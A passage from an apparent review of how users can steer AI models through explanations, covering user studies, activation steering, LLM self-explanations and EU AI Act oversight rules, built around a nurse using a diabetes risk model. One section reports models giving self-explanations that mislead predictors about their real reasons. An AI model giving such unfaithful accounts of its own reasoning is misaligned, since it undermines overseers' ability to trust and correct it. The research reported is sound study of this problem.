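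The next two experiments came closer to steering because participants edited explanations. A simple classifier labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and showed the five words that had counted most towards each answer. The researchers had deliberately made it treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as signs of history. One group gave no feedback, a second corrected the answers and rated the words, and a third also changed the list of words. The researchers told the second and third groups that the classifier would update between rounds and made them wait 45 seconds each time, but it never changed.

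| | Faces | Text, fixed order | Text, varied order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 crowd workers | 144 crowd workers | 94 computing students |
| Most detailed feedback | Redrawing boxes | Editing the list of words | Editing the list of words |
| Effect of more detailed feedback on trust | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Perceived accuracy over three rounds | Fell | Rose | Rose |
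| Actual accuracy | 80% throughout | 80% throughout | 80% throughout |

In the text experiments, the type of feedback had no significant effect on trust, perceived accuracy or how relevant the words seemed. All groups thought the classifier had become more accurate, including people who had given no feedback and had no reason to expect an update. The students also thought the explanations had improved. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that participants may have gradually come to accept the system's reasoning.

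The hospital therefore needs to compare nurses' ratings of the model before and after an edit with the same ratings from nurses who used an unchanged model for the same length of time. Otherwise it could credit the edit with a rise in ratings that might have happened anyway.

Honeycutt and colleagues think the tasks produced different results because finding a face has a right answer, while choosing the most important words is partly a matter of opinion. Correcting a face feels like fixing a mistake, but choosing words may feel like teaching the system one's own way of thinking. This is plausible, but they did not vary subjectivity within one experiment. The tasks also differed in that the text task included explanations, whereas the box around a face is part of the system's answer. Finding an effect in one experiment but not in another also doesn't show that the effects differ.

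A better test would show every nurse the same patients on the same screen. One group could correct mistyped glucose readings, which have a right answer, and another could decide how much BMI should count. The test should also let nurses choose whether to give feedback, since participants in all these experiments had to give the feedback their group was assigned.

### Explanations that make errors look reasonable

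A user who accepts a wrong output has no reason to correct the model. In *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020), 349 people judged how a neural network had classified handwritten digits. Some saw three similar images from the training data as an explanation. When the network had read a 6 as a 0, for example, the explanation showed zeros that looked like sixes. The others saw three unrelated digits.

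The explanations made wrong answers seem slightly more correct. On a scale from 1 to 5, they raised the average rating of wrong answers from 1.62 to 1.82 in the first experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the second. The explanations did not affect ratings of right answers or overall trust. People also rated individual errors as more correct when they saw more of them. The rating was 1.23 when 3% of the answers were wrong and 1.99 when 60% were, though people trusted the system less when it made more errors.

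These effects are small, and people still recognised most errors. But almost everyone can read digits, whereas a nurse often can't tell from a record whether a patient has diabetes. If her screen showed three earlier patients with diabetes from the same clinic as the reason for a flag, the flag could look well supported, even though those patients might be why the model learned to rely on the clinic.

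The opposite danger is that looking for faults makes people ignore good advice. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, hoped that practice debugging an AI would teach people when to rely on it. Their 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right in eight cases out of ten. The AI highlighted the words that had influenced its answer. After ten reviews, most participants corrected the highlights on eight others and learned what they had missed. They then judged ten more reviews with the AI's help.

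| Debugging groups | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when they had disagreed with it | 34% | 28% |
| Accepted the AI's advice when it was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

Debugging did not help people judge the AI. He and colleagues suggest that early exposure to its weaknesses made people rely on it too little. The practice cases may have contributed, since the researchers intended the AI to be wrong in half of them, while it was wrong in only a fifth of the other cases. However, a control group saw the same eight reviews without debugging or feedback, and changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the groups. The decline in reliance may therefore have had another cause, such as tiredness in a session that averaged 51 minutes.

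The participants' corrections did not change the AI, so the study provides little evidence about whether they could have steered it. Its results suggest that practice at finding faults won't necessarily teach nurses how common those faults are. Trainers should include correct and incorrect scores in realistic proportions, or tell nurses that the proportions are unrealistic.

### The explanation changes but the outputs do not

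As in the Rhino-Cyt example, an edit can remove the clinic from the explanation but not from the model. If the explanation is a list of attributions, the software might scale up the remaining ones to keep the total the same.

| For the nurse's patient | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.50 | 1.18 |
| BMI | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Clinic | 0.90 | Not shown |
| Model's output, z | 0.60 | 0.60 |

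The nurse now sees glucose at the top of the list, which makes good medical sense, and concludes that she has fixed the model.

A simple test is to switch the clinic field from 1 to 0 on the same record. If z still falls by 1.2, the model is still using the clinic. The software should also log the model version and the explanation version separately for every output. If an edit changes only the explanation version, technical staff will know that the edit never reached the model.

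### A confident user teaches the model an error

Now suppose the nurse's controls work perfectly, but she is mistakenly certain that the ward takes morning blood samples after breakfast, which would make glucose readings misleadingly high. She therefore relabels 50 flagged patients with high morning readings as healthy. The ward takes the samples before breakfast, and 30 of the 50 patients have diabetes.

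After retraining, the model flags none of them. The nurse got the change she intended, and the model's predictions match all 50 of her labels. But the model is now right about only 20 of these patients, down from 30. If the hospital tests the model on the labels she changed, its measured accuracy for this group will rise to 100%.

To find the error, the hospital should test a random sample of the patients she relabelled and keep the results where she can't edit them. The software could also record how sure she was of each correction. If laboratory tests confirm only 40% of the corrections she called certain, her certainty is a poor guide to whether a correction is right.

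People who know least may be the most likely to overrule a good model. In a study by He and colleagues, the AI was right in 8 cases out of 10, but the least accurate quarter of participants estimated 4.7 and the most accurate quarter estimated 6.9. One likely reason is that people without feedback judge an AI partly by how often it agrees with them, so those who make more mistakes see more disagreement and blame the AI.

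### Two users' corrections cancel out

Two competent nurses can each change the model as they intend and together leave it unchanged. On Monday, the day nurse is tired of false alarms and cuts the weight of BMI from 0.08 to 0.04, which lowers z by 1.2 for a patient with a BMI of 30. That night, a colleague who worries about missed cases puts it back to 0.08. Each nurse checks a few patients straight after her edit and sees the effect she wanted. A hospital that compares Monday morning's model with Tuesday's would find no difference, and might conclude that nobody uses the controls or that they don't work.

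Staff would see this immediately in a log of who changed which setting, with the old and new values. The weight moved by 0.08 in total, but the net change was zero. Staff could search the log for edits that reverse a colleague's recent change.

The conflict is harder to see if the nurses correct training data. One might add 40 copies of a record labelled "diabetes", and the other 40 nearly identical copies labelled "no diabetes". Neither nurse has reversed the other's changes, and neither can see the disagreement on her own screen, but the model learns a risk of about 50% for such patients. Technical staff can test for this by retraining the model with each nurse's corrections alone and then with both. If one set removes 30 flags, the other adds 30 and the two together change almost nothing, the corrections have cancelled out, and the ward has to settle the disagreement.

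### When a sense of control has value of its own

Some researchers argue that feeling in control can be useful even if the control is fake. Adenuga (2024), in *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, notes that people who don't feel in control may abandon a task or distrust their own actions. She suggests that illusory control could help in low-stakes settings, such as training environments, when a system can't act on everything users ask for. Game designers already give players illusory control to make them feel involved without changing a fixed story.

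The argument for fake controls is strongest when the false belief does little harm and the person deceived would probably accept the deception. Hsu and colleagues mention pedestrian crossing buttons that do nothing, which may make waiting more bearable. They consider fake controls on social media rarely ethical, because people use their feeds for many purposes, including news. They allow for exceptions, such as a platform that ignores requests for more dieting videos from a user with an eating disorder.

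Giving people a sense of control may bring little benefit, even in harmless settings. Hsu and Karahalios found that people who chose to watch an advertisement before a YouTube video rated the experience about the same as people who had no choice. What people like can also differ from what makes them feel in control. *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026) compared designs for TikTok's feed. Participants preferred the one that divided the feed into pages, but its measured effects were subtler than those of another design.

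A better reason to value the feeling of control is that it can persuade people to use a good system. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly. This willingness helps if the algorithm makes better decisions than its users. But those users had some real control, so the result supports small controls that work, not fake ones. Honeycutt and colleagues also cite evidence that users who feel a system is ignoring their feedback can become more frustrated than if they couldn't give any.

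Medicine has a similar debate about placebo pills. In a 2013 survey cited by Hsu and colleagues, 76% of people accepted a placebo treatment if the doctor was certain it would help the patient. The American Medical Association still requires the patient's consent. With a placebo, the person deceived is at least the one who might benefit. A fake control might make the nurse feel better, but her patients would still get wrong scores, and she would have less reason to report the fault.

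Fake controls would also be a bad way to train nurses to steer the model, because the nurses would learn to expect effects that their edits don't have. If the hospital can't act on a correction yet, the screen should show that the model hasn't changed and when technical staff will review the correction.

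## Steering language and image models

Suppose the hospital gives the nurse a chatbot that reads referral letters and answers whether a patient needs an early diabetes test. The hospital pays to use the chatbot's large language model, which a company trained on an enormous amount of text. The letters have no separate field for the clinic that someone could delete. The letterhead names the clinic, and the doctor's signature, the postcode and even the usual wording can also reveal it. Image models pose the same difficulty with pixels, which individually mean even less than words.

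The nurse can't retrain the model either, because the company holds its parameters and many other customers use the same model. She can use only the controls the company chooses to offer.

| Change | Who can usually make it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the prompt | Any user | One conversation |
| Save an instruction for every conversation | The user or the hospital, if the provider allows it | Until someone edits it or the provider replaces the model |
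| Strengthen or weaken a feature inside the network | Whoever runs the model | As long as the software keeps applying it |
| Retrain the model | Whoever holds the parameters, or customers if the provider allows it | Until the next retraining |

A language model calculates each answer from its fixed parameters and the text of the conversation. If the nurse adds "ignore which clinic sent this letter" to her prompt, she changes the text but not the parameters, so her colleague's next conversation starts without that sentence. This is a temporary intervention in Herrmann's sense. A saved instruction comes closer to steering, but its effect might change if the provider replaces the model.

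### Scoring groups of words

An attribution for every word in a letter would be long and hard to read, and the words that indicate the clinic may be spread over several phrases. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets users decide which words to score together.

The user writes a question and a rule that turns the model's reply into a yes or no, such as whether it contains the word "no". She then divides the text into groups of words. The software makes many copies of the text with random groups removed, requests ten replies to each copy and records how many satisfy the rule. It uses these results to estimate a Shapley value for each group, much as SHAP does for the fields of a patient record. The software needs only the model's replies, so it also works when the provider keeps the model's internals secret.

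In one example, a customer didn't want raw meat, and GPT-4o-mini correctly advised against a restaurant whose only dish was steak tartare. Scoring whole sentences showed that those about the tartare and the raw meat mattered most. A user then separated out phrases such as "signature and only dish" to check whether the model had used that fact. The new phrases scored highly, and the explanation's fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

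To measure fidelity, CafGa removes the groups from highest score to lowest and tracks how quickly the model's reply changes. It also does the reverse, adding the groups to an empty text. It uses the percentage of words removed or added instead of the number of groups, so that large groups have no advantage.

Grouping would help the nurse because her letters contain several clues to the same fact. Suppose the model recommends an early test in 9 out of 10 replies. It still does so in 8 if she removes only the letterhead, and in 8 if she removes only the doctor's name, but in just 3 if she removes both. Testing one clue at a time would suggest that the clinic hardly matters. With the rest of the letter in place, the Shapley value of each clue is

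$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 - 0.3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 - 0.8) = 0.3$$

and the two together account for 0.6. If the software scored every word separately, it would spread that 0.6 over the whole address and signature, and no single word might stand out.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar advantage for larger units. They showed a language model another model's answer to a question about a passage, then asked it to predict the other model's answer to a second question about the same passage. Naming the sentence with the highest attribution raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model explained, while naming the highest-scoring word made almost no difference.

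Ten people, six of whom had worked with machine learning, tried CafGa. The four novices rated its ease of use at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 5.0 among the others, though both groups found it helpful for understanding the model. Four experts compared the participants' explanations with those from two automatic methods and preferred the participants' in 64% of comparisons. The experts judged how helpful the explanations seemed, but nobody tested whether participants could use them to change the model's answers.

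With these scores, the nurse would know which phrases to remove from a letter before submitting it. She would have to do this for every letter, unless the hospital wrote software to remove the phrases.

### Writing counterfactual texts

Removing the sender also makes a letter look unusual, and that alone might change the model's output. A counterfactual text avoids this by replacing the clinic's details with another clinic's. But a program can't write such a text just by adjusting a number until the output changes, as it can with blood glucose, because the new text has to make sense.

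*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) presents iFlip, a method in which a language model edits a text to change the label that the classifier under study gives it, such as from "business" to "sports". If the label doesn't change, the language model gets feedback and tries again. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of important words or a written criticism of the last attempt. iFlip stops at the first success because further edits sometimes undo it.

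When the largest of three language models edited news articles in response to written criticism, it changed the label of 90% of them, compared with 64% for the best earlier method. On the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it succeeded in only 57% of cases when it edited the first sentence. Some of the gain came from trying again. In one comparison on news articles, the smallest model succeeded 74% of the time with no feedback, 79% with randomly chosen words as feedback and 80% with the words that SHAP ranked highest.

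A successful edit may still explain little, because if the program changes the clinic, the patient's symptoms and the doctor's tone at once, the nurse can't tell which change mattered. Across the experiments, iFlip's texts were slightly less similar to the originals than those from the earlier methods. Three people who rated ten of its examples were much more satisfied with them than with two alternatives, but they did not try to predict or correct the classifier.

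The classifiers were also much smaller than a modern chatbot and gave each text a fixed label. To use the method on her chatbot, the nurse would have to request a yes-or-no answer and repeat each question several times, because replies can vary. The result could serve as evidence of a fault or help her choose a wording that avoids it. Wang and colleagues also made classifiers more accurate on most data sets by training them on the edited texts, but a chatbot's users can't train it that way.

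### Changing a feature inside the network

Activation steering acts on the values a network calculates between its input and its output. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, built a tool for doing this with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. The user proceeds in four steps:

1. She runs a picture through the model and sees the label it predicts.
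2. She looks through a list of internal features, ranked by their contribution to that label, with pictures that activate each one.
3. She decides which feature might be causing a mistake.
4. She weakens or strengthens that feature, runs the picture again and compares the labels.

The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites CLIP's internal values as a sum of components that people can often recognise, such as "woman" or "written text":

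$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_j a_j \mathbf{v}_j + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

Here x is the list of internal values for the picture, a is how active a feature is, and v is the direction in which that feature pushes those values. The constant b is the same for every picture, and ε is the part of x that the features don't capture.

A feature's attribution is its activation multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with it. In one picture that the model labelled "nurse" instead of "doctor", the "woman" feature had an activation of 3.3 and an attribution of 7.1, so the rate was about 2.15. If the output followed a straight line, removing the feature would lower the score for "nurse" by 7.1. Neural networks rarely behave so simply, which is why the user needs the fourth step. She moves a slider, m, between −1 and 1, and the software calculates

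$$a' = a(1 + m)$$

Setting the slider to −1 removes the feature, 0 leaves it unchanged, and 1 doubles its activation to 6.6. An inactive feature stays at zero at any setting, so the tool can't add something the model hasn't detected.

Labarta and colleagues also give a medical example, in which the model misclassified a picture of a melanoma that had the word "regular" written across it. The feature with the highest attribution responded to text, and removing that feature restored the correct diagnosis.

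### What practitioners did with activation steering

Labarta and colleagues watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers use the tool for about 40 minutes each. Seven had never tried activation steering. In one task, words written on a picture misled the model. In the other, replacing a man with a woman made it predict a lower-status job. Participants first had only the attributions, then also got the sliders.

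With only attributions, all eight participants looked for features that seemed to go with the mistake, and two expressed strong trust because the explanations seemed plausible. With the sliders, all eight tested at least one idea by changing a feature and checking the result, and six now based their trust on how the model responded.

Everyone corrected the label in both tasks, after an average of 2.1 attempts in the first and 1.5 in the second. One person fixed the first picture on the fourth attempt without recognising the fault or the feature responsible. This is encouraging for usability, but a corrected label doesn't prove that the user understood the problem. Both faults were easy to see in the pictures. Everyone also used the attributions before the sliders, so practice may explain some of the change in how they reasoned.

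Seven participants mainly removed suspicious features, while two strengthened features they wanted the model to use. Labarta and colleagues think the interface encouraged removal because it ranked features by their contribution to the wrong answer.

Participants worried about the side effects of their changes. Three said that altering one feature could affect others, and two feared that strong changes would make the whole model worse. Three pointed out that correcting one picture doesn't show that the same change will work on others. One suggested a score showing how much each local correction worsens overall performance. The tool doesn't provide this score, which would be very close to the measure of side effects that the nurse's trial needs.

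Only one participant understood what the slider did. Four thought it adjusted the model's weights, and another compared it to fine-tuning, or further training. A nurse with the same misunderstanding might correct one picture and assume the model would treat the next one differently. Since even these specialists were confused, the screen should state which cases a change affects and how long the change lasts.

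These participants were not end users, and the study doesn't show that a nurse or dermatologist could find the right feature. Labarta and colleagues found only two earlier studies that measured how people experience activation steering. One asked 12 people mainly about the usability of a tool. In the other, 190 people rated texts that researchers had steered toward particular emotions. The raters noticed the intended emotions, but steering too strongly made the texts less coherent. This second study shows that people can notice the effect of steering, but it doesn't show that they can use steering to correct a model.

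### A dashboard for the chatbot's picture of its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar control for chatbot users. The prototype, TalkTuner, estimates the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal values of Llama 2, an early model with public parameters. A panel beside the conversation shows each estimate, and the user can click to correct it.

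The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise these characteristics in conversations written by language models playing different people. To change an estimate, the software adds a multiple of a probe's direction to the model's internal values, so that the model answers as if the user were, for example, an older adult. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers steered in opposite directions, using 30 test questions per characteristic, and matched them to the intended characteristics in 93% to 100% of cases.

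An explanation can be accurate without showing the best place to intervene. In TalkTuner, the probes that were best at reading a characteristic were not the best at changing it. For gender, changes made with the reading probe succeeded in 80% of cases, compared with 93% for a separate control probe. TalkTuner therefore uses reading probes for the display and control probes for the buttons.

Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, tried an ordinary chatbot, a version with the display, and a version with the display and buttons. They asked for advice on clothes, travel and exercise. After six turns, the chatbot's inferences about them were correct 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, the inferences were correct more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

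Even a wrong estimate of the user could explain an answer. One man got suggestions for dresses, and the panel showed that the model had classified him as a woman, which was the information he needed to correct the advice. Five participants preferred the buttons to rewriting prompts because the buttons were simpler.

The buttons also changed things that users hadn't asked to change. When one man set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. In the researchers' own test, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii after the same setting was applied, although it had suggested some before. Three participants got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Nearly half of the participants found biased responses of some kind, so the controls helped users find faults, although they also caused some.

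Participants said the dashboard made them feel more in control, but the study had no placebo buttons and did not measure how often each click had the intended effect. The dashboard also shows only the characteristics its designers chose, so it wouldn't help the nurse unless someone had trained a probe for the referring clinic. Her provider would have to build the dashboard, because activation steering requires access to the model's internal values.

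### Asking the model for its reasons

The nurse could ask the chatbot why it recommended a test. It might answer that the patient's glucose and weight were high, which would sound convincing whether or not the clinic had influenced the recommendation. Researchers test such explanations by changing the input and checking whether the explanations help someone predict the new answer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models judged cases from seven data sets, among them records of diabetes and heart disease. Five other language models then predicted their answers to similar cases, with and without the explanations. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieved:

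$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, for example, the explanations have removed a quarter of the errors. In practice, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors, depending on the model, so they contained information about every model.

But in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although anyone relying on its stated principle would have predicted that it wouldn't.

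People may benefit less from explanations than language models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to changed yes-or-no questions. With its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 questions, that difference could well be due to chance. Some participants changed a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that didn't determine the answer. GPT-4 is an old model, but any interface that offers a model's reasons as an explanation could also raise users' confidence more than their accuracy.

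Reasons that a model writes before its answer may be more informative than reasons it adds afterwards. In Hong and Roth's comparison of words and sentences, step-by-step reasoning raised the rate of exact predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while later justifications raised it by only 3 to 4. One model's reasoning also helped predict other models' answers, though somewhat less, so much of its value must have come from information about the question rather than about the particular model.

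### Reading the network without changing it

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's internal values are a better source of explanations than its own words, using faults that arose in ordinary conversations. For example, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The original names had apparently caused the mistake.

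The researchers gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Some agents could use one of three tools that read the model's internal values, including sparse autoencoders like those in Labarta's study. None of the tools improved the predictions, and the result was the same with agents from three companies.

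The tools' output usually included both the concept in the edit and the behaviour, but hardly ever a statement that one caused the other. For one tool, such explicit statements appeared for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agents change any internal values, because that would have been too close to running the experiment itself. Their result is therefore not evidence against activation steering, but it suggests that Labarta's participants were right to base their trust on the model's response rather than the list of features.

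Training a model to predict how edits would change its own answers worked better, though it did not clearly outperform a strong outside model. When the model was trained to explain itself in open-ended text, its explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

### The weakest link

Steering depends on the explanation, the user's correction and the control that carries out the correction. For large pretrained models, the control is the weakest of the three. The explanations are also unreliable, but the nurse can check them by changing a letter and asking again, whereas she has no similar way to make up for a missing control. Rewriting her prompt affects only one conversation, and the studies of activation steering and dashboards tested changes only to single pictures or conversations.

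A hospital that ran an open model itself could apply the same internal change to every letter, which would be steering in the full sense. It would still need evidence about side effects and about whether nurses can choose the right feature. None of the user studies above measured either on a set of new cases.

Meanwhile, the hospital can at least measure the fault. It could take 100 past letters, copy each one with another clinic's details, and request 30 answers to every version, for a total of 6,000. Karvonen and colleagues' investigations, each with 5 to 15 experiments of this kind, cost only about $1 to $2. The hospital should repeat the test when it adds a standing instruction and whenever the provider updates the model. If the clinic's details still affect the answers, the nurse can show the provider which letters are affected, but the provider decides whether to correct the model.

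## Meeting the legal and organisational conditions in high-risk use

European law limits a provider's freedom to ignore the nurse's complaint, but it gives her only limited power over the model. The main law is the AI Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems and are divided between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. If a company sold the hospital the diabetes model, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. If the hospital assigned the nurse to oversee the model, she would have the power to reject a score or stop the model, but not to change how it scores the next patient.

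### What the AI Act requires of oversight

An AI system can count as high-risk for two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I, which include the rules for medical devices. Or its purpose may be listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. Software that estimates a patient's risk of disease usually falls under Annex I, and a loan officer's software usually falls under Annex III.

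The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same dates for deployers.

The European Commission's online text of *Article 14* lists what a provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

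| What the overseer must be able to do | The nurse's version | Effect on the next patient's score |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She notices that one clinic's patients get unusually high scores | None |
| Stay aware that people tend to over-rely on such outputs | She makes her own assessment before she looks at the score | None |
| Interpret the output correctly | She reads a list of factors with the clinic at the top | None |
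| Disregard, override or reverse an output | She records a low risk for one patient | None |
| Intervene in the operation, or stop the system safely | She switches the model off | The next patient gets no score |

A provider could meet this list with a clear screen, an override button and an off switch. The Act mentions "intervene" together with a stop button, so the word fits Herrmann's temporary interventions better than editing the model, though one could argue that it covers both. Article 14 does not forbid a steering control, and a provider could include one among its built-in oversight measures.

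For medical devices, even the requirements in the table may change. The Omnibus requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product-safety law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act. In those areas, the Commission can limit the Act's requirements, including Article 14.

The European Commission's online text of *Article 26* sets out the hospital's duties. The hospital must follow the provider's instructions and choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the model, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. If it has reason to think the model endangers people even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the model and tell the provider and the responsible authority.

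A hospital that found that its model missed diabetes because of the clinic's name might have to report the fault and suspend the model. The provider must correct a system that breaches the Act, but can choose how. It might remove the clinic field or only add a warning to the instructions.

### When an edit makes a new system

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. The assessment covers the system as it is at that time and any changes the provider has planned. Once the nurse has steered the model, the hospital may be using a version that nobody has assessed.

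Not every change matters legally. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a change is a "substantial modification" only if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, or alter its intended purpose. For the nurse's model, the test would probably give these results.

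| Change | Did the provider plan it? | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse overrides one score | Not needed, since the model stays the same | No |
| Nurses switch off the clinic field with a control that the provider assessed in both positions | Yes | No |
| The hospital's technicians retrain the model without the clinic | No | Yes, if this affects compliance, for example through lower accuracy |
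| The hospital uses the screening model to rank referred patients by urgency | No | Probably, because the purpose changes |

CERRE, a Brussels research centre, discusses a case very similar to the nurse's. An employer uses its vendor's own interface to change the weights that rank job applicants and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. These changes may alter the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. CERRE does not settle the case and wants the European Commission to clarify such cases. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) do not help, because they cover only which systems are high-risk, and they are not binding. CERRE's series on the Act had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how strict the rules are.

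It is also unclear whether an improvement counts as substantial. Removing the clinic could make the model fairer but less accurate, and the definition covers changes that affect compliance for better or worse. The European Commission's online text of *Recital 128* is broader and covers any change that "may affect" compliance. The idea draws on the EU's general guide to product rules, where the test is instead whether the hazard has changed or the risk has grown. Under that test, a correction that removed a fault without adding a new hazard would probably not be substantial.

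A hospital that makes a substantial modification to an AI system becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on a provider's duties. A nurse could cause this with a few clicks, by using a control that the original provider never assessed. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 43*, the modified system needs a new conformity assessment even if only the current deployer goes on using it. Under the product guide, the modifier can skip tests of anything the change did not affect. This saves little work if the hospital has retrained a neural network, because retraining can change any output.

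The Omnibus may also discourage providers from fixing faults. If a type of system is on the market before the high-risk duties start, the provider can keep selling it without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A company that removed the clinic field in September 2028 might therefore have to make the whole system meet the new duties, while a company that ignored the nurse would not. Medical-device law would still apply to both, and removing one field may not count as a significant change, but the risk of losing the exemption could deter such fixes.

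### Edits that the provider plans in advance

Nurses could edit the model with the least legal risk if the provider planned for their edits before the first assessment. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes such learning as automatic adaptation, so the rule may not cover a model that changes only when a nurse edits it. The provider could still rely on the definition of substantial modification, which excludes any change foreseen or planned in the initial assessment.

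The more freedom nurses have to change the model, the harder it is for the provider to test every version in advance. If the model has ten fields and nurses may switch off any combination, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions. If they may switch off at most two, there are 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, which a provider could test one by one. If the software retrains on each hospital's records, the provider cannot test the versions in advance. It would have to specify how the software retrains and which tests each new version must pass.

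The United States has a separate procedure for such plans. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power in 2022 to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with the results they must achieve
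- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the protocol limits the risks

The manufacturer can then release a change without applying to the FDA again, as long as the change follows the plan. For the diabetes model, a plan might allow the manufacturer to remove fields that record where patients came from, require a test on records from five hospitals, and forbid release if the new version misses more cases than the old one.

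The FDA reviews the plan before it authorises the device. Under the AI Act, the type of system determines whether anyone outside the company checks the plan. An outside body normally assesses a medical device like the nurse's, but providers of most Annex III systems, including credit-scoring software, assess their own systems. In both jurisdictions the company writes the plan, and a nurse has no right to have her correction included.

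A planned change to one system can also cause problems in others. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to two others, which advise on anaesthesia and watch for complications on the ward. The first system's provider retrains its model under an approved plan and improves it for elderly patients. This changes the distribution of scores, so the other two systems may receive inputs outside the range their makers tested. The combination could become less safe even if each system still complied on its own. A plan for the nurse's model should therefore list every system that uses its scores.

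### Feedback loops

Some systems keep learning after they go on the market. Article 15 of the Act also requires their developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the data these systems later learn from.

Steering can start such a loop. Among the clinic's patients, 65 of the 100 with a glucose of 120 and a BMI of 30 have diabetes. After the nurse sets the clinic's weight to 0, the model flags none of the 100. Suppose staff still test 20 of them, chosen at random, and find 13 cases. If the records list the other 80 as healthy, the next version will learn that such patients have a 13% risk. It will give similar patients lower scores, so staff will test fewer of them and find even fewer cases.

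The hospital gets the right estimate from the same 13 cases if it trains only on the patients it tested, because 13 out of 20 is 65%. This works only because staff chose those patients at random. If doctors had tested the patients who looked ill, the estimate would be too high. The hospital should therefore keep testing a small random sample of unflagged patients for as long as the model learns from its own ward's data. The nurse's original fault may also have come from a feedback loop, if the clinic's high scores led to more tests and so to more recorded diabetes.

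### What patients can ask for

Patients already have some rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law permits such a decision, the person can often give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions.

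In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice clarified the right to an explanation of automated decisions in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested that saying how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, a court or data protection authority has to see it and weigh the two sides' interests.

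This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed, partly with the GDPR in mind. It also has the same weakness, since an explanation that mentioned only the patient's glucose could be true and still leave out the clinic's influence. Such an explanation probably would not reveal the principles the model actually used, and one that included the clinic would be safer.

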